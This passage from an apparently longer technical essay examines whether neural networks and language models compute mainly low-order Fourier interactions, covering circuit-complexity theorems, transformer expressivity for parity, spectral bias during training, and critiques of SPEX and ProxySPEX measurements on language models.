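The logits are the natural choice if we want a short list of interactions. They are also close to how the network works, since its last layer adds up contributions to each logit, apart from a rescaling step. But a list for one logit does not predict behaviour until we know the highest rival logit, which varies with the input, so we need lists for the rivals too.

Small errors in the score also become larger errors in the decision. If a list predicts a logit difference with an R² of 0.99, and the remaining 1% of the variance behaves like independent normal noise, the list gives the wrong word on 3.2% of inputs when the cutoff is at the median score. With an R² of 0.9, it is wrong on 10%.

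The decision determines behaviour, and its interactions do not depend on how we scale the score. However, a list of its interactions can omit features that affect the score. For example, the sign of 3x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is always x₁, so the list for the decision contains only x₁. If another feature cancelled most of x₁'s contribution, x₂ and x₃ would also affect the decision.

A more serious objection is that an analyst can remove interactions by choosing the scale after seeing the data. If two features each raise an output, and both together raise it further, some increasing rescaling of the output always makes their effects additive. Geneticists face the same problem when they choose a scale for measuring a trait.

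Suppose the first word in the two-feature example began a harmful command. An analyst scanning the logit list for dangerous combinations would find two main effects and no pair, even though the model prefers that word only when both features are on. Using logits avoids choosing a scale after the fact, because the network fixes it, but the analyst still has to apply the cutoff and list which combinations cross it.

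No increasing rescaling of the output can remove an interaction that reverses the direction of a feature's effect. If a feature raises the output when another is off and lowers it when the other is on, it does so on every increasing scale. In an additive function, each feature always changes the output in the same direction, so none of these scales makes the function additive. Negation, which can turn praise into criticism, is an interaction of this kind.

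## Do circuits and transformers of limited depth compute only low-order functions?

A network turns scores into something like decisions in layer after layer, so the order of its interactions could grow quickly with depth. But in 1993 Linial, Mansour and Nisan proved that a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with few layers has nearly all its Fourier weight at low order. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also have a fixed number of layers, but the theorem covers only a simplified version of them.

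In these circuits a gate may read any number of inputs. The depth d is the largest number of AND and OR gates on a path from input to output, and the size M is the number of gates, counting the inputs. As stated by Hatami, the theorem is

weight above order t ≤ 2M · 2^(−t^(1/d)/20),

for on/off outputs and fair-coin inputs. To leave out at most ε of the weight, it is enough to go up to order (20 · log₂(2M/ε))^d. For a fixed depth this is polylogarithmic, meaning a power of the logarithm of the size.

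A single AND or OR gate is close to a low-order function because it either reads few variables, and so has low order, or reads many and is almost constant when its inputs are independent, uniformly random bits. The difficulty is extending this argument to several layers.

### The switching lemma

The proof uses random restrictions, which leave each variable free with probability p and otherwise fix it by a fair coin flip. Johan Håstad proved in 1986 that if a function is an AND of ORs that each read at most t variables, the probability that no decision tree of depth s computes the restricted function is at most (5pt)^s. With p = 1/(10t), the bound is 2^(−s), regardless of the number of ORs.

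To see why, we can build the tree by taking the ORs one at a time. If the restriction turned on some variable in an OR, the OR is satisfied and we can drop it. If it turned off every variable in the OR, the whole function is off. Otherwise some variables in the OR are free, and the tree reads them all before moving to the next OR. Each free variable adds a level to the tree and doubles the number of branches. But a variable that the restriction did not turn on is free with probability at most 2p, so each level contributes a factor of at most 4p.

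Suppose the bound is α^s for the remaining ORs, with α = 6pt. Summing over the possible sets of free variables gives at most α^s · ((1 + 4p/α)^t − 1), which is below α^s. Håstad's more careful count lowers the constant from 6 to 5. Because the ORs can share variables, the full proof shows that the bound holds even given that the restriction makes some other function constantly 1.

A decision tree of depth s can be written as either an OR of ANDs or an AND of ORs, with at most s variables in each inner gate. We can therefore switch the two lowest layers of a circuit from one form to the other, so that the new middle layer has the same kind of gate as the layer above it and the two merge. After repeated restrictions that together leave a fraction 1/(10^d · s^(d−1)) of the variables free, the whole circuit can be computed by a decision tree of depth s, except with probability at most M/2^s.

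Parity does not simplify in this way, because fixing some of its variables leaves the parity of the others, or its negation. A depth-d circuit for the parity of n bits therefore needs at least 2^(Ω(n^(1/(d−1)))) gates.

### From restrictions to Fourier weight

Fixing variables shrinks each term to its free members. Averaged over all restrictions, the weight of the restricted function above order k is

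Σ f̂(S)² · P(more than k members of S stay free).

A decision tree of depth k has no terms above order k, so this average is at most M/2^k. A term of order t has pt free members on average. If pt = 2k, a term of order above t keeps more than k free members at least half the time, provided k is not too small. The weight above order t is therefore at most 2M/2^k, and setting k = t^(1/d)/20 gives the theorem.

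Ravi Boppana used restrictions to bound total influence. A restriction multiplies total influence by p on average, and a decision tree of depth s has total influence at most s. With s = 2 log₂ M, the original circuit's total influence is therefore at most about s/p, which is (C log M)^d for some constant C. Stopping one restriction earlier improves the exponent to d − 1, because the remaining circuit is an OR of ANDs or an AND of ORs whose inner gates read at most s variables each, and its total influence is still at most a constant times s. The majority of n bits has total influence of about 0.8√n, so a circuit of fixed depth and modest size cannot compute it either.

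### How low is the order?

Avishay Tal sharpened the theorem in 2017 to

weight at order k or above ≤ 2 · exp(−k/(C log M)^(d−1)).

Reducing the error ε now raises the order only by a factor of log(1/ε). For formulas, which are circuits where each gate feeds only one other gate, *Criticality of AC0 formulae* (2022) improves the bound further by dividing log M by roughly the depth.

Since C is unspecified, the table assumes it is 1. It gives the order needed to capture 99% of the weight.

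| Depth | 1,000 gates | 1,000,000 gates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 73 |
| 3 | 253 | 1,011 |
| 4 | 1,746 | 14,000 |
| 5 | 12,000 | 193,000 |
| 6 | 83,000 | 2.7 million |

Circuit size includes the inputs, so a circuit with 1,000 gates has fewer than 1,000 variables, and the bound rules nothing out at depth 4 or more. With a million gates, it rules nothing out at depth 6 or more. "Low order" here means low compared with an enormous number of variables, which is still too high for a person to read the interactions.

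Better proofs cannot do much to change this, because small circuits can compute large parities. Divide 225 bits into 15 groups of 15. We can write the parity of each group, and its negation, as an AND of 2^14 ORs, and the parity of the 15 results as an OR of 2^14 ANDs. The two middle layers are both ANDs, so we can merge them, which leaves a depth-3 circuit with about 508,000 gates. All of the circuit's Fourier weight is on a single term of order 225.

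Tal also showed that the absolute values of the coefficients at order k add up to at most (C log M)^((d−1)k), regardless of the number of variables. For an OR of ANDs, the absolute values of the pair coefficients therefore add up to at most a constant times (log M)². For an arbitrary on/off function of a million variables, that sum can exceed 500,000.

The 1993 theorem immediately implies that the low-degree algorithm can learn the circuits it covers, as *On the Pauli Spectrum of QAC0* (2023) notes. If the circuit's size is polynomial in n, this takes n^(polylog n) steps. This running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning that it grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than 2^n. It is still impractical at the orders in the table. Mansour conjectured that for an OR of m ANDs, some m^(O(log(1/ε))) terms carry all but ε of the weight, which would make the list much shorter.

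The method also assumes fair-coin inputs. But Leslie Valiant's 1984 definition of learning requires success under every input distribution, as Servedio explains. *Learning AC0 under Locally Sampleable Graphical Models* (2026) uses Tal's bound to learn these circuits under some correlated distributions.

### Gates that count

The theorem fails once gates can compare a count with a cutoff. Let the gate Tⱼ be on when at least j of the n inputs are on. If c inputs are on, then T₁ to T_c are on and the rest are off, so

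T₁ − T₂ + T₃ − T₄ + …

is 1 when c is odd and 0 when c is even. One more threshold gate reads off the parity. A circuit of depth 2 with n + 1 threshold gates therefore has all its weight at order n. A single threshold gate is far more limited: by Peres's theorem, at least 95% of its weight lies below order 2,140.

How far the gates can count makes the difference. *Tight Correlation Bounds for Circuits Between AC0 and TC0* (2023) studies circuits whose gates can compute anything, provided that their output no longer changes once k inputs are on. With k around log M, these circuits keep the exponentially small tails that Tal proved. (AC0 is the class of AND/OR circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size, and TC0 is the same class with threshold gates.)

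### Which class do transformers belong to?

An attention head gives each token a score, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens. Whether a transformer of limited depth computes only low-order functions depends on how its attention heads convert the scores into weights.

Under hard attention, the token with the highest score gets all the attention weight. *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* (Hao, Angluin and Frank, 2022) shows that these models are in AC0. Each head copies from one position, so after a fixed number of layers an activation depends on a bounded number of tokens and their positions, and O(log n) bits can describe it for an input of length n. A table of polynomial size can therefore compare two scores, and a single AND of such comparisons checks whether a token beats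 all the others. It follows that hard-attention transformers with a fixed number of layers cannot compute the parity of long inputs, and that their Fourier weight is concentrated at polylogarithmic order or below.

Real transformers spread their attention over many tokens, so they can count. A head that gives every token equal weight outputs the fraction of bits that are on. In *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*, Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2021) proved that transformers with floating-point activations fall within TC0 if their heads divide the weight equally among the tokens tied for the highest score. Later work by Merrill, Sabharwal and Lena Strobl gives similar threshold-circuit bounds for soft attention with limited precision. But TC0 contains parity, so these bounds don't limit interaction order.

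A small transformer can compute high-order terms. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) describes one with two attention layers and an MLP between them. The first attention layer averages the D bits of a term, the MLP uses 4(D + 1) units to convert that average into the term's parity, and the second attention layer adds up the terms. A parity of 100 bits needs about 400 units, which is fewer than an MLP layer has even in small language models.

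Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) proved in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* that, without an MLP, one attention layer with k heads can compute the parity of k bits but not of k + 1 bits, at any width or precision. The difference between its two output scores is a sum of k ratios, one per head. Each numerator and denominator is a sum of terms that depend on one token each. Multiplying by all the denominators, which are positive, keeps the sign and gives a polynomial with at most k tokens in any product. The decision is therefore the threshold of a score of order k, which cannot be the parity of more than k bits. By Kane's bound, the decision's total influence also grows only slightly faster than √n for fixed k, while the total influence of parity on n bits is n.

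For the matching construction, let c be the number of bits that are on, and take

(c − 1/2)(c − 3/2) … (c − k + 1/2) / ((c + 1)(c + 2) … (c + k)).

This expression changes sign between every two consecutive values of c from 0 to k, so its sign gives the parity. It also splits into k fractions with denominators c + 1 to c + k, and each head can compute one of them. Almost all functions of n bits need far more heads, at least a constant times 2^n/n². One layer with 2^n heads can compute every function of n bits.

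### Possible but fragile

A transformer with soft attention and fixed weights has a different limitation on long inputs. Each of n tokens receives at most a constant divided by n of the attention. Hahn used this in 2020 to show that without layer normalisation (the step that rescales each activation vector), flipping one bit changes the output at any other position by at most O(1/n). If its scores must clear a fixed margin, such a model therefore cannot compute any function that depends on single bits on long enough inputs. This rules out parity, but also FIRST, a function that copies the first bit and that transformers learn easily.

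In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed a transformer that computes parity for inputs of every length n, though training did not find such a solution. Their construction relies on layer normalisation, which divides an activation vector by its standard deviation, so a difference of 1/n becomes large when the standard deviation is tiny.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, measured how much amplification a function requires. Their "blowup" is the product, over the layers, of the largest normalisation factor in each (plus one). On random inputs, the average squared blowup must be at least about

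total influence/(C · √(n log n)),

where C depends on the size of the weights. For parity it must grow like √(n/log n), while for majority a constant is enough on average.

Large blowup makes a solution fragile. Hahn and Rofin proved that if the activations have more than 12 dimensions per layer of the network and the output is ±1, then on long inputs even tiny random changes to the weights produce a mean squared change in the output of at least about the total influence divided by the input length n. For parity this bound is 1, the same change as replacing the output with 0. For majority it tends to zero as n grows. These models can therefore compute parity, but the weights that do so on long inputs are isolated points.

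### What random weights compute

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, asked how much of weight space each function occupies. In practice, layer normalisation adds a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. They proved that with any such constant, a transformer cannot compute a non-constant function with a fixed margin once inputs are long enough. With a constant of 10^(−5) and 12 layers, however, their bound on the blowup is about 10^30, so the theorem alone rules out nothing at the length of real texts.

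Without the constant, with probability 1, a transformer with random weights has at least N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) inputs on which no single flip changes the output, at every sufficiently large length N. Here D is the number of activation dimensions and L is the number of layers. With 768 dimensions and 12 layers, the bound is about N^27. A random on/off function has about one such input. Parity and FIRST have none, so the weights that compute either of them at all lengths have zero volume.

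This alone does not imply low order, because N^27 is a tiny fraction of the 2^N inputs. Parity altered near that many inputs would still have nearly all its weight at order N. A much stronger lemma in the proof shows that, if all outputs clear the margin, then for any fixed long input, with high probability over the random weights, no single flip changes the output. The expected total influence, averaged over inputs, therefore tends to zero, so a typical random transformer of this kind is almost constant on long inputs.

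The lemma also seems to conflict with a conjecture in the same paper, that the set of weights computing majority with a fixed margin has positive volume. When the vote is nearly tied, flipping one input can change the majority, and the score must then cross the whole margin. The lemma implies that such a large change is vanishingly unlikely.

Kövér and colleagues argue that the same bias constrains trained models. If training worked like Bayesian updating from the random starting weights, it could never give positive probability to a set with zero volume. They acknowledge that training is not exactly Bayesian, and their theorems do not cover it. The argument also does not rule out learning a function on inputs up to a fixed length. If some weights compute the function with a margin, it occupies positive volume, because slightly different weights still get all the finitely many answers right.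 The volume falls to zero only when the weights must be right at every length at once. This fits their experiments, in which transformers learned FIRST and majority at moderate lengths but failed on parity.

### Writing out the steps

All these limits apply to a single pass through the network. A model that writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, runs again for every token and can read its earlier results. To compute the parity of n bits, it can write the running parity after each bit. Each step is an XOR of two bits, which has order 2, but the final answer has order n in the original input. The number of steps, instead of the number of layers, limits the order. Hahn and Rofin note that parity is also no longer fragile when the model can write these steps.

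Chain of thought may also make learning easier. *Minimalist Softmax Attention Provably Learns Constrained Boolean Functions* (2025) reports that without it, transformers cannot generalise well on some simple Boolean functions. Lintilhac and Shaikh derived an upper bound on the test error of a transformer that fits its training data with small weights and a flat loss. The bound's main term grows with the number of Fourier terms times the cube of their order. For the parity of T bits, they report that the bound grows linearly with T when the model writes out the steps and exponentially when it does not.

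A large upper bound doesn't prove that learning fails, and this one is loose. For ten pairs among 20 bits, the fully proved version needs about 2 billion examples to be informative, although only about a million different inputs exist. A version that replaces one term with a measured estimate needs 8,192 examples.

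## Does training favour low-order functions?

A transformer may be able to compute a high-order term but be unlikely to learn it. Neural networks trained by gradient descent tend to fit the simple parts of a target first, which is called spectral bias. If language models share this bias, most of their interactions could be of low order even though the architecture does not require it.

Early work measured simplicity by frequency rather than interaction order. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer network on 200 points of a curve, the sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the low frequencies first, even when the highest-frequency wave was ten times as strong as the lowest. Small random changes to the trained weights also degraded the high frequencies first. But they found that high frequencies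 become easier to learn when the inputs lie on a more complicated surface.

Their curve has a single input, so each wave is a main effect. But frequency and order are related. If we switch on the bits of a parity one at a time, the output flips at every step, which is as fast as a function of bits can oscillate.

### Why wide networks learn low orders first

Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, related the bias directly to interaction order. They studied networks so wide that each weight barely moves during training. Such a network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. Its kernel K(x, y) measures how much a training step on input y changes the output at input x.

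For a standard network without attention and with d inputs coded as ±1, K(x, y) depends only on the share of positions where x and y agree. Let zᵢ = xᵢyᵢ, which is 1 where they agree and −1 elsewhere. Then K(x, y) = Φ(z̄), where z̄ is the average of the zᵢ and Φ is a function set by the architecture. Since y^S = x^S · z^S, averaging over y gives

E[K(x, y) · y^S] = x^S · E[Φ(z̄) · z^S].

So if the network's error contains a multiple of x^S, training responds to that part with only a multiple of x^S. The size of the response depends only on k, the number of variables in S. We can estimate it by expanding Φ in powers of (z₁ + … + z_d)/d. The product z^S first appears in the kth power, with coefficient k!/d^k, so the response is about 1/d^k times the kth derivative of Φ at zero.

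Each part of the error therefore shrinks at its own rate, as Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved for kernels of this kind in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*. With 1,000 variables, each additional order takes very roughly 1,000 times as long to learn.

The number of training examples also limits the order that can be learned. There are about d^k/k! products of order k of d variables, and a method with fixed features needs roughly that many examples to tell them apart. Yang and Salman note that images with 576 pixels have about 5 × 10^11 products of order 5, while ImageNet has about 15 million images. By the same count, a trillion examples would be enough for order 4 with 1,000 variables, but only for order 2 with a million.

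The bias depends on the network's design. Yang and Salman found it in networks with ReLU activations, but they could make it arbitrarily weak in networks with S-shaped activations by adding layers and enlarging the weights. In the extreme case, an untrained network computes something close to a random table.

*Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks* (2022) shows that the bias toward low frequencies holds on new inputs as well as on the training data, for several deep architectures in the same wide-network regime. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) measured the bias in image classifiers. Changes that raised accuracy on a standard set of small images tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall, but lower frequencies near the examples of each class.

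Real networks also change their features as they train. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a theorem about the fixed-feature regime may explain why training converges without explaining how a network learns features.

### Transformers on strings of bits

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, compared small transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads its input one token at a time. They measured total influence divided by the number of bits, which is the probability that flipping a random bit changes the output. A random function scores about 1/2. Untrained transformers mostly scored far lower than that, and lower than LSTMs.

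They then trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels. Sensitivity started low and rose throughout training, and once both had fitted every label, the transformers were less sensitive than the LSTMs. On juntas with 10% of the training labels flipped, the transformers learned the function almost perfectly, while the LSTMs memorised the noise.

These juntas included parities, such as the parity of 4 bits out of 40, which has a sensitivity of only 0.1 but all its weight at order 4. The experiment is also an easy case, because 40 bits have only 91,390 subsets of size four.

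### Climbing a staircase

In the wide-network theory, a term of order 3 is equally slow to learn whatever other terms the target has. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, showed that this changes once a network can learn its own features. They compared

x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

as functions of d fair-coin bits. Any method with fixed features needs on the order of d³ examples for either one. A two-layer network trained by gradient descent can learn the second from a number of examples proportional to d, but not the first.

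To see why, consider one hidden unit that applies a smooth activation σ to a weighted sum w·x. The gradient for weight wᵢ is proportional to

E[error · σ′(w·x) · xᵢ].

When d is large, each starting weight is tiny, so we can treat them all as zero. Then σ′ is a constant, and the gradient for wᵢ is proportional to the main effect of xᵢ. In the staircase function only x₁ has a main effect, so only w₁ moves. After that, σ′(w₁x₁) is approximately σ′(0) + σ″(0) · w₁x₁, so the x₁x₂ term contributes to the gradient for w₂. Once w₂ has moved, the x₁x₂x₃ term moves w₃ in the same way. If the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone, there is no main effect to start the process.

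The general condition is that we can order the function's terms so that each adds at most one new variable. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ satisfies it, although it has no terms of order 2 or 3. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ does not, because x₃x₄ adds two new variables at once. Abbe and colleagues proved that the condition is necessary for learning from a number of examples proportional to d, and that it is sufficient except for a negligible set of functions, some of them highly symmetric.

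Many functions meet this condition. Every monotone on/off function does, because each of its relevant variables has a main effect. So does the address function with 10 address bits, which has a million terms of order up to 11, though its symmetry might make it one of the exceptions. The theorem keeps the function fixed while d grows, so it doesn't show how the amount of training needed depends on the function's size. Even so, the condition restricts how the terms connect, not their order or number.

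### A parity with no lower steps

A lone parity is still learnable, because the starting weights are small but not zero, and they leave a faint signal. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, worked this out for a single ReLU unit that starts with every weight equal to 1. If the target is the parity of a set S of k bits, the first gradient for weight i is, apart from its sign,

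E[x^S · xᵢ · (1 if at least half the bits are on, else 0)].

The last factor is (1 + MAJ)/2, where MAJ is the majority of all n bits. So the gradient is half a Fourier coefficient of majority. If i is in S, multiplying by xᵢ cancels the xᵢ already in the product, leaving a coefficient of order k − 1. If i is not in S, the coefficient has order k + 1 and is much smaller.

For a parity of 4 bits out of 101, the gradients are about 0.0004 for the relevant weights and 0.00001 for the others. Averaging over 200 million examples is enough to tell them apart. In general, a parity of k bits out of n takes about n^(k−1) examples, which is 10^18 for four features out of a million.

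Barak and colleagues trained two-layer networks, transformers and several other designs on parities of 2 to 4 bits out of 10, 20 or 30. Every design succeeded within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs, given a suitable learning rate. The error typically stayed at the level of guessing for most of the run and then fell suddenly.

During the plateau, the weights moved steadily while the error stayed flat. A random search sometimes succeeds early, but none of a million trials did, so the networks were not searching at random. The number of training steps grew roughly as a power of n on these small problems, and the exponent rose as n increased.

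This kind of learning is hardest when the inputs are fair coins. When features are rare, parities have lower-order terms, as XOR did in the p-biased expansion, and gradient descent can learn those first. Abbe and colleagues' theorem covers only fair coins, so extending it to rare features is plausible but unproved.

### Noise stability in trained language models

All of these experiments used small networks or artificial targets. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, February 2026) reported measurements on GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma, three pretrained language models that are small by current standards. It argued that noise stability is a better measure of simplicity in transformers than total influence, which was by then in common use under the name average sensitivity.

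They first measured each token's geometric influence, the average absolute size of the output's derivative with respect to that token's input. In sequences of 256 tokens, every token had some influence, but only 5 to 10 each had at least a tenth of the total. The first and last tokens were consistently the strongest, so part of the concentration reflects position rather than meaning.

Haris and colleagues compare these 5 to 10 tokens with a limit of 1,024, which they attribute to Friedgut's junta theorem, and conclude that the theorem is too loose. The comparison shows little. Shares of the total influence add up to 1, so no function can have more than ten variables with at least a tenth each, and a limit of 1,024 exceeds the number of tokens. The figure equals 2^(I/ε) when ε is a tenth of I. This formula omits the unspecified constant in the exponent, and with the constants in the earlier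 proof the limit is vastly larger. Friedgut's theorem also assumes an on/off output, and it limits how many variables an approximation needs, not how many are strong.

Five strong tokens alone hold at least half of the total influence, but the other 246 or more could still matter together. One could test this by holding the strong tokens fixed, redrawing the rest and measuring how much the output changes.

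Their second result is a set of limits on the Fourier weight at degree 15 and above.

| Model | Limit from average sensitivity | Limit from noise stability |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Gemma | 0.043 | 0.0157 |
| GPT-2 | 0.003 | 0.0005 |
| RoBERTa | 0.19 | 0.02 |

These are upper bounds, not measured weights. The first column presumably uses the bound from the first section, total influence divided by the degree. The second rests on the fact that noise with correlation ρ multiplies the weight at degree k by ρ^k. Suppose noise removes a fraction δ of the function's mean square. Terms of degree T or more lose at least a fraction 1 − ρ^T of their weight, so their total weight is at most δ/(1 − ρ^T). To push this below ε, we need

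T ≥ log(1 − δ/ε)/log ρ.

Both logarithms are negative, so T is positive. Lemma 1 in the main text takes the logarithm to base 1/ρ, which reverses the sign. With ρ = 1/2, δ = 1% and ε = 2%, it gives T ≥ −1 instead of the correct T ≥ 1. The proof in the appendix has the right formula.

A more serious problem is that, if the table follows the paper's formulas, its figures must be shares of the mean square, which includes the constant term, and not of the variance. Total influence is never less than the variance, so the first method cannot limit the weight above degree 15 to less than 1/15 of the variance, or 6.7%. The second method has the same floor, because noise removes at least a fraction 1 − ρ of the variance, and 1 − ρ^15 is at most 15(1 − ρ). Seven of the eight figures are below this floor. If an output has mean 10 and standard deviation 1, its variance is only about 1% of its mean square,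 so a limit of 0.02 would allow all of its variation to be of high order. We therefore cannot get the R² of a low-order list from the table.

The theory also measures degree in Hermite polynomials, the counterpart of Fourier terms for normally distributed inputs. A high power of a single variable has high degree but is still a main effect. An upper bound on degree is still an upper bound on the number of variables in a term, because a term that involves more than 15 variables always has degree above 15.

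Haris and colleagues also tracked stability during training. A small transformer learning a noisy parity of k bits started out very stable, and its stability then fell towards that of the parity itself, ρ^k. This fall began before the error on new inputs dropped, another sign of hidden progress. Adding a reward for stability to the training objective cut the steps needed to learn addition modulo 113 from about 4,500 to 3,300. With this reward, a tiny language model trained on 1,000 examples reached 70% accuracy in about 1,000 steps instead of 4,000.

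### What a bias can support

A bias determines which functions a network learns first, and which it ends up with when several fit the data equally well, but the data can override it. Bhattamishra and colleagues' transformers fitted random labels perfectly, and the transformer trained on parity lost its initial stability because the target was unstable.

A low-order list will probably still fit a trained model well on typical inputs. Fitting the terms with the most weight reduces the average loss most, and the mechanisms above lead training to learn the low-order ones sooner. This is a good reason to start with main effects and pairs, but their R² has to be measured.

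The theorems and experiments also concern the network's inputs, such as pixels, bits or tokens, and do not directly cover features inside the network. If one layer stores x₁x₂, the triple x₁x₂x₃ is only a pair for the next layer, made of x₁x₂ and x₃.

If training does build interactions step by step, a researcher could search for them in the same way. Suppose each large term extends another large term by one variable. With 500 known pairs among a million features, the researcher would have about 500 million triples to test, instead of 1.7 × 10^17. The search would miss a triple with no lower-order terms leading to it, and gradient descent can learn such a triple if it has enough data.

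## How much interaction has been measured in language models?

If training favours low orders, a short low-order list should fit a language model well on typical inputs. Several groups have measured how well such lists fit. They pick some variables, switch off random subsets of them, record one number from the model each time and fit a list to the results, then compute R² on new subsets. Main effects explain from less than a third to more than 98% of the variance, depending on what the researchers switch off and which output they record.

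### Masking words and sentences

SPEX, the sparse transform method described earlier, treats the words or sentences of a prompt as variables and switches one off by replacing it with a placeholder token. Kang and colleagues tested it on film reviews, where the output is the score for the positive class from DistilBERT, a small classifier. They also tested it on two sets of questions answered by a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP questions require counting or arithmetic over a passage. For both question sets, the output measures how probable the model's original answer remains after part of the text is replaced.

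The table gives average R² on new random masks, for the best main-effects method and for SPEX.

| Task | Variables | Runs per input | R², main effects | R², SPEX | Terms on SPEX list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 16–31 words | 21,504 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 209 |
| Film reviews | 512–1,013 words | 39,000–43,000 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 86 |
| HotpotQA | 16–31 sentences | 21,504 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 96 |
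| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 28,000–31,000 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 73 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 22,000–28,000 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 77 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 39,000–43,000 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 36 |

Forty thousand runs are enough to estimate a thousand main effects with little error, so the main-effects R² is close to the true share of variance at order 1. About half the variance on the longest DROP passages therefore comes from interactions. SPEX finds little of it, since its list reaches an R² of only 0.55. As the reviews get longer, the SPEX list gets shorter and its R² falls, which suggests that SPEX is missing more terms rather than that the model uses fewer.

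For DROP passages of 32 to 63 words, Kang and colleagues could also fit every pairwise interaction. Main effects and pairs together explained 0.53 of the variance. Sampling error in the roughly 2,000 coefficients can explain only a few points of the remainder, so about two fifths of the variance seems to come from interactions of order 3 or above. A list that stopped at pairs would describe this model's behaviour on masked DROP passages poorly.

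SPEX has a clear advantage only when there are too many variables to fit every pair. On reviews of 32 to 63 words it scored 0.93, against 0.90 for fitting all pairs, and on HotpotQA inputs of 32 to 63 sentences it scored slightly below that method (0.57 against 0.59). Its near-perfect scores on the shortest inputs mean little, because with up to 14 variables it runs the model more times than the full table has rows.

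Some individual interactions are easy to interpret. In a HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the largest three-way interaction was among the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. Kang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini, a closed OpenAI model, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, and it answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a fourth-order interaction among the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever" that pushed the model towards the wrong answer, as if it were responding to the familiar version.

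### Using a hierarchy to save runs

Tens of thousands of runs per prompt take a lot of compute for a large model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number by using a pattern they found in SPEX lists, where removing one variable from a large term usually leaves another large term. They took lists with an R² above 0.9 for film reviews and captioned images, selected the k largest terms on each, and removed one variable at a time from each term. On average, the smaller set was also among the k largest more than 80% of the time.

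That figure overstates the pattern somewhat. Removing the variable from a main effect leaves the empty set, whose coefficient is the constant. If the constant is among the largest terms, every main effect therefore passes automatically, and a list of 200 terms with 150 main effects would score at least 75% even if no pair on it contained a variable whose main effect was also listed. Stronger evidence is that Butler and colleagues could build up nearly 100% of the largest terms one variable at a time, with every intermediate set also on the list. This resembles the staircase property that helps gradient descent learn high-order terms.

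We should expect this pattern if words mostly combine by AND, which has main effects as well as a pair term. XOR has only the pair term, so the finding suggests that XOR-like combinations of words are rare in these models.

ProxySPEX uses the hierarchy by fitting gradient-boosted trees to the masked runs. These are a long sequence of small decision trees, each predicting the errors left by the earlier ones. ProxySPEX then computes the trees' Fourier coefficients from their structure and keeps the largest. For the film reviews and captions, about 200 coefficients gave the same R² as the full set. Butler and colleagues report that on these two tasks the method needs about a tenth as many runs as SPEX for an equally good list. They also report that its lists are 15% to 25% more faithful than main effects across their four datasets.

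The experiments still took many runs, with budgets of 2 to 8 times n · log₂ n, or about 1,300 to 5,300 runs for n = 100 variables and 9,000 to 36,000 for n = 500. It is also unclear which models were used for the question-answering tasks, because the main text names Llama models with 8 billion parameters, while the appendix names the 3-billion-parameter model that SPEX used.

### Interactions with no lower-order trace

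A decision tree chooses each split greedily, picking the variable that reduces the error most. Suppose a model's output on a 500-word input is the parity of five of the words. No single split reduces the error, so the tree picks its first variable by chance. Even if it picks one of the five words, the error doesn't fall until the same path has split on all five. If the splits are random, the chance that a path's first four are all on relevant words, so that splitting on the fifth would reduce the error, is about one in 500 million.

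Thousands of trees might find a pair by chance, because a single lucky split is enough. Butler and colleagues simulated the harder case with ten random sets of five variables and no smaller terms, and the trees performed poorly. SPEX can decode a set of five directly if it is alone in its bin.

We therefore cannot use ProxySPEX to determine whether language models contain such terms, because it would usually miss them. The SPEX lists are better evidence, since SPEX does not assume a hierarchy. But they cover only two tasks and small models, and they leave out up to 10% of the variance.

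### Attention heads

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They set the outputs of random subsets of the 96 heads in three consecutive layers to zero and measured the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history. They repeated this 5,000 times for the first three layers, three middle layers and the last three, which took about 2.5 hours of computation per group.

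They then used each list to choose which heads to keep. On the 111 remaining questions, the models pruned with ProxySPEX were more accurate than those pruned with main effects or with the best of 5,000 random choices. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, made up a larger share of the variance in the last layers than in the first.

Two design choices probably add interactions. The first was to scale up the output of the remaining heads in a layer after removing some, so the effect of one head depends on how many others remain. This scaling applies at every depth, so it cannot by itself explain the increase. The second was to measure accuracy, which counts decisions, and decisions have more high-order weight than the scores behind them.

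### Removing features from a sparse autoencoder

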